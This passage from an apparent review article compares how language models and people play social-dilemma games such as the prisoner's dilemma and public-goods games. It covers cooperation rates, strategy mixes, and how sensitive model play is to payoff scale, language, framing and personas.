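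The result also depended on how the researchers obtained Llama's answers. When they asked for a one-word choice, Llama cooperated almost at random. The human-like pattern appeared only after they led it through the reasoning step by step and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors. They had the human results while they developed this procedure, so some of the fit may come from choosing a procedure that worked on these games. For a stricter test, they used Llama to predict cooperation in 320 games that people have not yet played, and preregistered a human experiment to check the predictions.

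All of this concerns population averages. Cera Palatsi and colleagues deliberately made no attempt to simulate individual people.

### Two populations with the same average

A large population can have a cooperation rate of 50 per cent because every player tosses a coin in each round, or because half of the players always cooperate and the other half never do. If players meet at random and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average player earns 2.25 points per round in both cases. Every coin-tosser can expect to earn that amount, but in the divided population the defectors average 3 points per round and the cooperators 1.5.

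One move from each player can't distinguish these populations, because half of the moves will be cooperative in either case. The difference shows only when the same players move several times. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates is about 0.16 among the coin-tossers and 0.5 in the mixed population.

The human averages in the festival experiment come from a mixture of phenotypes. If everyone had followed the rule for their phenotype exactly, with the Undefined players tossing coins, the Optimists, the Trustful players and half of the Undefined would have cooperated in games where R > T but S < P. That is 43 per cent of the sample. A model could reach the same figure by cooperating at random in 43 per cent of its runs. Its 20 runs of one game are also not linked to its 20 runs of the next, so no simulated person could be an Optimist in both.

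Averaging across several models can also produce a misleading match. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma under the conditions of an earlier human experiment. These are the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Chance of another round | People | Six models together | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 100.0 |
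| 0.5 | 27.4 | 38.4 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.75 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 98.7 |

In the bottom row, where the chance of another round is 0.75, the six models' combined cooperation rate is almost identical to the human rate, although one model hardly ever cooperates and another nearly always does. GPT-4o's rate is also close to the human rate. But people cooperated four times as often at 0.75 as they did when there was no chance of another round, and neither the combined rate nor GPT-4o's showed a similar increase. The match at 0.75 therefore looks like a coincidence.

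The same caution applies to the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The average human cooperation rate, about 37 per cent, is near the middle of the models' range, but the four frontier models from Anthropic cooperate 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time and OpenAI's two newest small models cooperate only 1.5 to 6.3 per cent of the time. The human figure also comes from one-shot games, while the models played repeated ones.

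### How much one model varies

For a single model to stand in for a population, its play has to vary from game to game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models, most of them in 30 runs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. For six models, the cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 0.00 across runs, because five always cooperated and one always defected.

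None of the twelve had an average cooperation rate between 20 and 50 per cent, the range Bin Tareaf takes from earlier human studies. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the missing spread, because human averages depend heavily on the game. People in one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments cooperated 76 per cent of the time, which is also outside that range.

The public-goods results show that a model can match the human average without varying from run to run. People typically contribute about half of their money in the first round, and eight of the eleven models with enough data came close to this. One of them, Qwen3-14B, averaged exactly half in every run. It still passed the test, which compares only the means. By the tenth round, the human average had fallen to about 15 per cent, and no model matched it. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed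 the same and one contributed less.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with the people who played 100 rounds for Montero-Porras and colleagues. Their prompt called the moves Blue and Yellow and told the model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. The table gives the cooperation rates for people and three of the models:

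| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated more than 87 per cent of the time in both conditions. Unlike people, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Phi's rate with a fixed partner was only half the human rate, though Gao and Raffo call it relatively close. It was roughly the rate at which people cooperated with changing partners, and Phi's rate with changing partners was roughly the human rate with a fixed one. Averaging the two conditions therefore gives 39 per cent for Phi and 42 per cent for people, which might look like a good match.

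They also report that people's cooperation varied more than any model's. This is probably true, but their comparison can't establish it. They measured variation across blocks of ten rounds, and they appear to have run only one 100-round game for each model in each condition. The human variation includes differences between more than 90 people as well as changes over time, while a model's variation includes only changes over time. The changing-partner condition also differed for the models, because each played against a copy of itself with no memory.

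Even a model that matched the human average by cooperating 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner might not have played like these people. Most of them mainly experienced either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so few individuals cooperated at close to the average rate.

### Models as fixed-depth reasoners

The models may lack variety because each one reasons to a single depth, whereas people differ in how deeply they reason. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

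One of the two games is the beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who doesn't think strategically (level 0) picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects others to do this and picks 33.3, a level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, and so on towards zero. Human guesses are spread over several of these levels and average 36.7. Each size of model instead gave the same one or two numbers nearly every time.

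The largest model picked 44.44 whatever its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This number is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, and can't be reached by starting at 50 and repeatedly taking two-thirds. The model may have reasoned that the average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense, and that if everyone sees this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. This makes its level of reasoning less clear.

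Teo found that raising the temperature to vary a model's answers mostly widened the spread around its usual answer, without creating groups of players at other levels. Pooling different model sizes and settings came closer to the human spread. On Teo's measure of relative dispersion, one configuration scored 0.109, the pooled population 0.179 and people 0.200. But the pooled population could nearly match the human spread and still contain the wrong mix of players.

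Of the two games, only the public-goods game is a social dilemma, where players can help the group at their own expense. It can therefore test whether a model reproduces the human mix of cooperators and defectors, which the beauty contest can't. Groups of four play for ten rounds, and each player receives 20 tokens per round. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while contributions from every size of model rose on average, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round.

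Teo attributes this to models that hold one level throughout the game and don't revise their beliefs about the other players. When told what the others gave on average, the largest model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, depending on the temperature, which is similar to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate conditionally. So the model can respond to others much as people do, but its contributions don't decline in actual play.

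Another possible explanation is that all four players are copies of the same model. Suppose each player starts by giving 10 tokens, and then gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the average that the others gave in the previous round. Four such players will give 10 tokens every round. If a free rider who gives nothing replaces one of them, the other three give 10, then 8, then 7.2, and their contributions fall towards 6.7, even though none of them has changed its rule or revised its beliefs about the others' types. The lack of variety among the players could therefore explain some of the missing decline. Placing the model in a group with scripted free riders would help to separate the two explanations.

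### Different roles in a group

Variety between players can also help a group to coordinate. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate, but after each round they learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

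Suppose that the sum of four players' numbers is 20 too low. If each player adds 20, the sum will be 60 too high, but if only one adds 20 and the other three keep their numbers, the group succeeds. In games where players learned the size of the error, 4 per cent of people in small groups, 12 per cent in medium-sized groups and 19 per cent in large groups never changed their number. No model player did this in any condition.

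Human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error on average, while groups of models corrected about 139 per cent and so tended to overshoot. Individual people were steadier than individual models but differed more from one another. Combining different models didn't solve the problem, since medium-sized and large mixed groups used all 15 rounds in every game where they learned the size of the error. The models did better in small groups that learned only the direction of the error, where all of them finished in fewer rounds than people did.

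Maini and colleagues used older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their game is also not a social dilemma, because all players want the same outcome and nobody gains by letting the others down. A person who never changes their number may be helping the group coordinate, but we can't infer from this whether they would copy, forgive or exploit a partner in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Building human variety into a simulation

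Researchers can also give each copy of a model a different description of the person it should imitate. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, did this for repeated public-goods games. They had a language model score real players on up to 30 traits, based on what each player did and wrote. They then gave these profiles to simulated players and compared the results with those of new people playing under new rules.

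Na and colleagues measure fit using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated results would have to move to match the human ones. Unlike a comparison of means, it detects differences in spread. If everyone in one population cooperates half the time, while half of another population always cooperates and the other half never does, the means are identical but the distance is 0.5. They rescale the distance so that 100 is the fit expected between two groups of people and 0 is the fit of a reference prediction based on random contributions.

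| What each simulated player receives | Score |
|---|---|
| No description | −1.0 |
| General-purpose personas (three collections) | −8.7 to 18.6 |
| One trait from a real player | 65.5 |
| All traits from a real player | 62.5 |

The one trait is how sharply the player cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Adding it greatly improved the fit, although the 95 per cent interval for its score is wide (37.6 to 68.1). Ordinary personas improved the fit much less, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making the copies different from one another.

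Some of the human-like spread comes directly from people, because each profile includes a real player's score and the evidence for it. The model still had to turn this information into reasonable play under new rules. But the comparison used each group's earnings rather than individual contributions, so a simulation could match the spread of group results without containing the right mix of individuals.

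### People playing against models

Some experiments have people play against a model. In an early example, Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a machine. In separate simulations, GPT-4 had been unforgiving, never cooperating again with a scripted partner that defected once and then cooperated in every round.

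Some of the people played against a version of GPT-4 that predicted their next move before choosing its own. This slightly increased how often both sides cooperated but had no detectable effect on people's scores. The two results are compatible because the payoffs differ little: two players together earn 16 points in a round when both cooperate and 10 otherwise. If mutual cooperation rose by 5 percentage points, each player would gain only 0.15 points per round on average, too little for the experiment to detect. The experiment had no group with human partners, so it didn't test whether people play differently against a machine.

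*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) included such a group. Its 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. One group could chat with it before every round, another before the first round only, and a third not at all. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

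| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, before first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, before every round | 54 | about 77% | 69% |

A single chat raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. That difference was only marginally significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

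Anwar and Georgalos then applied the strategy frequency estimation method with six candidate strategies. The one unfamiliar strategy punishes a defection for two rounds and then returns to cooperation. The last row gives the share of rounds after a defection by either player.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, before first round | AI, before every round | Person, before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
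| Always Defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always Cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| Rounds after a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 28.5% |

In the group without chat, the average cooperation rate was near 50 per cent, but players behaved very differently from one another. According to the estimates, 40 per cent of people always defected, and nearly everyone else followed a strategy that opens with cooperation. GPT-5.2's own play in the same games was far more uniform. It cooperated in at least 98 per cent of first rounds, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for people, and the method assigned 90 per cent of its play to Tit-for-Tat. Its estimated error rate was 3 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for people.

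When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy was Tit-for-Tat with a human partner and Always Cooperate with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the machine. If so, people used different strategies with the two partners even though their cooperation rates were fairly similar. The two groups that chatted with the AI had even closer cooperation rates, 84 and 85 per cent, but the estimated share of people playing Grim was 12 per cent in the group that could chat before every round and 56 per cent in the other.

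The estimates for these groups are much less certain than the cooperation rates, because Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim differ only in rounds after a defection. With chat before every round, each person who played the AI had only about five of these rounds out of 30. The 40-percentage-point difference in Tit-for-Tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the 25-point difference in Always Cooperate is not (p = 0.062).

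GPT-5.2's estimated share of Tit-for-Tat was 90 per cent without chat and 47 per cent with chat before the first round, while its share of Grim rose to 43 per cent with chat. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to differences in the histories of play the AI encountered, not to a change in its strategy. This could also explain some of the apparent change in people's strategies, since human and AI partners also produce different histories.

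People who played the AI also had more time for each chat than those who played another person (120 seconds rather than 40), and they took part in Lancaster rather than Birmingham. The messages don't show which rules people followed, because 97 per cent of the statements between human partners contained no identifiable rule, and none described Tit-for-Tat.

The main obstacle is that the AI rarely defected first. With chat before every round, cooperation broke down in 31.7 per cent of games, and the person defected first in 95 per cent of those. People who would forgive the AI for defecting first therefore had very few chances to behave differently from people who would retaliate.

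## The same game presented differently

Players should change their play when the incentives change, but a type is only worth naming if it stays the same when only the presentation changes. If a model copies its partner when the payoffs are in dollars but always defects when the same amounts are in cents, the Tit-for-Tat label describes its play under only one version of the prompt. Researchers have tested whether behaviour stays consistent by changing a game's numbers, language, story or labels while keeping its structure fixed.

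### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues multiplied penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. With a multiplier of m, defecting saves a player 2m points in that round if the partner cooperates and 4m if the partner defects, so it is the better choice in any single round at every scale. The multiplier also doesn't change which of two plans for the whole game has the lower expected penalty, so game theory predicts that it won't change how the game is played.

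This makes the test unusually clean. If a prompt describes the other player as a friend, a model may reasonably expect more cooperation, and no theory gives the right size for that effect. Here the predicted effect is exactly zero. But all five models' cooperation rates varied with the multiplier:

| Model | Lowest rate (multiplier) | Highest rate (multiplier) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 (0.25) | 0.452 (1) | 0.081 |
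| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 (100) | 0.494 (0.1) | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 (1,000) | 0.872 (0.25) | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 (0.01) | 0.680 (5) | 0.243 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 (0.01) | 0.910 (2) | 0.636 |

Judging by the uncertainty in Claude's ten rates, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.05, so a good part of Claude's 0.081 may be noise. Still, when Han and colleagues shuffled the multipliers among Claude's games, only about 1 shuffle in 400 gave a range of at least 0.081. Grok's range is far too big for chance to explain.

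Grok and GPT cooperated more once the payoffs were no longer tiny, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's and Gemini's rates rose and fell. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at a payoff multiplier of 0.01 and the most cooperative at 2. It also varied at larger multipliers, with cooperation rates of 0.877 at 10, 0.654 at 100 and 0.865 at 1,000.

The zero prediction assumes that a player cares only about the penalties and doesn't react to how the numbers look. But a player might also dislike betraying a partner as much as losing 1 point, whatever the multiplier. Ignoring later rounds, this player would cooperate at a multiplier of 0.1, where defecting saves 0.2 or 0.4 points, and defect at 1, where it saves 2 or 4. This behaviour is consistent but depends on the scale. Something similar could apply to the models, because the interrogation story and the persona line stay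 the same while the numbers change. However, a fixed dislike of betrayal would make cooperation fall as payoffs grow, which is the opposite of what Grok and GPT did.

A small check suggests that number formatting isn't the main cause, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its cooperation rate changed by about 0.01 when the payoffs were written with three decimal places instead of two, but by 0.096 when the multiplier changed from 0.1 to 1 with three decimal places in both cases. Han and colleagues also repeated four of this model's conditions and got rates within 0.04 of the originals. They suggest a further test that describes each outcome only by its rank, without numbers.

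### Different sequences at the same rate

The multiplier also affected the kinds of sequence the models produced. Claude cooperated at almost the same rate at the smallest and largest multipliers, 0.407 and 0.401. But 20 per cent of its records matched exactly one of the four named strategies at the smallest multiplier, compared with only 3.5 per cent at the largest. Across all the models, nearly all such matches are games of constant cooperation or constant defection, so Claude probably mixed its moves in more games when the payoffs were large. This change isn't visible in its average cooperation rate, though most of it would be visible in its rates for individual games.

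For Grok, the share of games that exactly matched a single strategy also fell, from 45 per cent at the two smallest multipliers to 17 per cent at the others. But more of its games fitted several strategies at once as it cooperated more, and its average distance from the nearest strategy was lower at the largest multiplier than at the smallest. The fall in single matches therefore doesn't mean that its play became less regular.

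Much of the effect was already present in the first round, before a model could react to its partner. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 0.762 across the multipliers. Gemini's varied by 0.367 in the first round and 0.194 in later rounds, though first-round ranges are somewhat inflated because they rest on fewer decisions. In self-play, a different first move also changes the history both copies react to, so it may cause part of the later change.

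### Personas that reverse

The multiplier also changed how the models responded to their cooperative and selfish personas. The table shows the "cooperative" players' cooperation rate minus the "selfish" players' rate. At the two smallest multipliers, every payoff in the prompt is 1 or less.

| Model | Multipliers 0.01 and 0.1 | Multipliers 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 |
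| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.911 | −0.679 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 |

For Claude and Gemini, the persona had the expected effect at larger payoffs and the opposite effect at small ones. Claude's overall rate does not show this reversal. At a multiplier of 0.01, its "cooperative" players cooperated about 30 per cent of the time and its "selfish" players 51 per cent. At 1,000, the two figures were swapped.

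The interrogation story may explain some of the negative values, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police, which means betraying the partner. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for Qwen and Grok, which reversed the persona at every multiplier. It doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini would interpret the word differently when the numbers are small. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed its persona in the expected direction at all ten multipliers.

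Pham and colleagues tested a different kind of persona in the race game, describing the company's executive at one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Across the seven models, the increase in the Unsafe rate from the lowest level to the highest ranged from 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano to 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and was 81.6 for Claude Opus 5. We would expect some increase, since the description more or less tells the model how to play. People's measured risk preferences barely predicted their Unsafe rates, but a preference that someone already has isn't comparable to an instruction. A sentence that changes a model's Unsafe rate by 80 points must also move many of its races into different clusters, so a label like "cautious" is not very informative without the prompt that produced it.

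### Languages and stories

These are the cooperation rates in Han and colleagues' five prompt languages, with the original payoffs:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
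| Grok 4.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The Chinese and Arabic columns need particular caution. Han and colleagues kept FAIRGAME's published templates unchanged, and in these two languages the templates list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. If a model treated the penalties as rewards, the option that counts as cooperation would always score higher (10 instead of 6 against one move, and 2 instead of 0 against the other), although both players would do better if neither chose it. The model would then be playing a prisoner's dilemma with the two options swapped, and if it defected, it would be counted as cooperating.

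Large differences remain without those two languages. For example, GPT's rate was 0.86 in English and 0.50 in Vietnamese. The effect of the multiplier also depended on the language. Grok's rate in English varied from 0.14 to 1.00, whereas Qwen's in French stayed between 0.33 and 0.41. The flaw doesn't create these ranges, because the wording within each language is the same at every multiplier, but it could affect their size in Chinese and Arabic.

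Changing the story had even larger effects on some older models. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari, reading approximate rates from its published charts. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials when the prompt set a prisoner's dilemma in a business meeting, but in 98.7 per cent when the prompt described a conversation between friends. With the same change, LLaMa-2's rate rose from 3.3 to 91.3 per cent and GPT-3.5's from 8.7 to 32.3 per cent. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's smaller change doesn't show that it is a better player, because a model that ignored the game entirely wouldn't react to the story either.

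### The model, or the model with its prompt

It's possible to put a rough number on how much a cooperation rate depends on the model alone. Han and colleagues calculated an average rate for each of the 250 combinations of model, language and multiplier, and then divided up the variation between these averages:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Each model's own response to the multiplier | 17.9% |
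| Each model's own response to the language | 17.0% |
| Multiplier, shared by all models | 5.8% |
| Language, shared by all models | 1.5% |
| Everything else | 12.3% |

The model accounts for more of the variation in cooperation rates than any other factor, but for less than half of the total. Models respond differently to changes in the prompt, so subtracting a standard amount can't correct for its effect, and a cooperation rate measured with one prompt describes the model only with that prompt.

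Behavioural types may also depend on how the game is presented. The clusters in the race game come from games with one standard description, and nobody has checked whether the same clusters would appear with another. But some differences between models persist when the scale changes. At each of the ten multipliers, Qwen had the largest share of records that matched exactly one strategy, between 42 and 77 per cent, while Claude's share never exceeded 20 per cent. Qwen's tendency to stay with one move for a whole game therefore looks like a fairly stable trait, even though the persona largely determines which move it is.

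Researchers could also describe a model by how its play changes from prompt to prompt, rather than by a single strategy. Heller and Tubul found something similar in people, whose mix of strategies depends on how risky it is to cooperate. But those people were responding to different incentives. A description that also has to list the units, language and story of each prompt is much longer, and it may still fail to predict how the model would play under a new prompt.

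### People respond to stakes and framing too

People also fall short of game theory's ideal of ignoring how a game is worded. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report that Liberman, Samuels and Ross found people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. So it would be unfair to conclude that only people have behavioural types just because models react to wording.

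People can also respond strongly to the size of the stakes. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, had residents of suburban Tokyo play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for 300, 800 and 1,500 yen. Among the 151 people who had given nothing in a separate game with a single stake, 71.5 per cent cooperated for 300 yen and 24.5 per cent for 1,500. That 47-point drop is larger than the range of any model except Grok, although it comes from the people whose choices had the most room to change. The drop also appeared when people knew their partner had already cooperated, so fear of exploitation can't explain it. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as moral, and do the right thing when it costs them little. This resembles the player above who puts a fixed value on not betraying a partner.

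These people saw all three stakes and could compare them. A model starts each game with no memory of the others, so experiments in which each person sees only one stake are a better comparison. They mostly find weak effects:

- *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment in which 37 per cent of people cooperated in a laboratory and 47 per cent did so online for a tenth of the money, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. (*A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* uses these figures to test its own predictions.)
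- In the American game show *Friend or Foe*, cooperation didn't vary with stakes between $200 and $16,000, according to the review by Yamagishi and colleagues.
- Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, did find less cooperation at larger stakes among contestants on the British show *Golden Balls*.

All these experiments changed how much money people could win. The closest human equivalent of the multiplier test changes only the units. In *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, Furlong and Opfer (2009) reported that people cooperated more when the reward was 300¢ instead of $3. Economists later failed to reproduce the effect, even in a direct replication. So there is no good evidence that changing only the units affects people as much as it affected Grok or GPT, but nobody has tested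 Han and colleagues' ten multipliers on people.

### Whether a model can follow the game

A player who doesn't understand a game may rely more on how it looks. Messé (1971) reported that instructions designed to improve people's understanding of a repeated prisoner's dilemma increased their cooperation, while the size of the reward had no significant effect.

Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, understood the race game. They collected 685 answers to 41 questions, many of them in several wordings:

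| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoffs for one round | 100% |
| Recall the rules | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but often couldn't apply them. Giving it a verified calculation raised its accuracy from 52.1 to 75.6 per cent. A model like this could produce plausible races without being able to weigh the prize against the risk of a setback.

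But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isn't one of the seven models whose races Pham and colleagues clustered, so the audit doesn't show that any of those seven misunderstood the game. The audit is also harder than the race in one respect, because during play the software updates the state and includes it in every prompt, so the model doesn't have to track it.

In a separate test, Pham and colleagues added a card to the prompt showing how each combination of moves would affect the company's payoff, progress and risk in that round. The Unsafe rate was 52.0 per cent without the card (95 per cent interval 48.0 to 55.9) and 60.8 per cent with it (51.2 to 67.9). The intervals overlap and each version had only 30 races, so this is weak evidence of an effect. Only 3.3 per cent of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference built up later. Even a real effect would be hard to interpret, because the card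 might correct the model's arithmetic or draw attention to the immediate payoff, which always favours Unsafe.

Another test replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and described the race using eight different stories. When P meant Safe, play differed between a story and an abstract description in six comparisons, by up to 34.0 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, no comparison showed a difference, although swapping the letters should in theory not affect play.

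Pham and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They switched the meanings of the letters between odd and even repetitions instead of trying both in each, so other differences between repetitions could have contributed. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, with 12.5 per cent accuracy on updating the state and 17.2 per cent on the final result. When they asked for single moves at saved points in the race, so that one changed answer couldn't affect the next, the largest gap was 16.7 points. This suggests that feedback between rounds can amplify a small effect of wording.

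### What a model works out about its opponent

To copy or punish an opponent on purpose, a model has to track what the opponent is doing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examines this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripted opponents. It saw the last ten rounds and was told the chance of another round was 70 per cent.

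The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and what its own next move would be. The table compares its answers before any reasoning and after all of it. The best move is the best reply to the opponent's actual strategy.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | After | Probability of best move, before | After |
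|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always Defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Coin-tosser | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning clearly helped the model to recognise an unconditional cooperator, which it then exploited. But reasoning halved the probability of the best move against Tit-for-Tat, the only opponent in the table that always rewards a return to cooperation. In 94.6 per cent of the Tit-for-Tat rounds where the model's final answer was wrong, it had held the right answer earlier in the round. The model also expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

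Some of these errors were unavoidable. After ten rounds of mutual defection, Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Always Defect all fit the visible record. The model could have tested for Tit-for-Tat by cooperating once, giving up 1 point. If the opponent was playing Tit-for-Tat, cooperating from then on would have earned 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 for continued defection.

The model's moves reveal much less about what it knew of its opponent than its answers do. In the last ten rounds, the average probability of defection was 0.98 against Always Cooperate, 0.93 against both Grim and the coin-tosser, and 0.73 against Tit-for-Tat. The model could tell an unconditional cooperator from an unconditional defector most of the time, though its moves alone might suggest a player that nearly always defects. The multiple-choice question may have helped, because it names the five possible strategies and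 the model might not have considered them all unprompted. The study also didn't test whether changing the model's belief about its opponent would change its move. It did find that the answer about the opponent usually settled earlier in the reasoning than the choice of move, and that changes in the answer predicted changes in the move better than the reverse.
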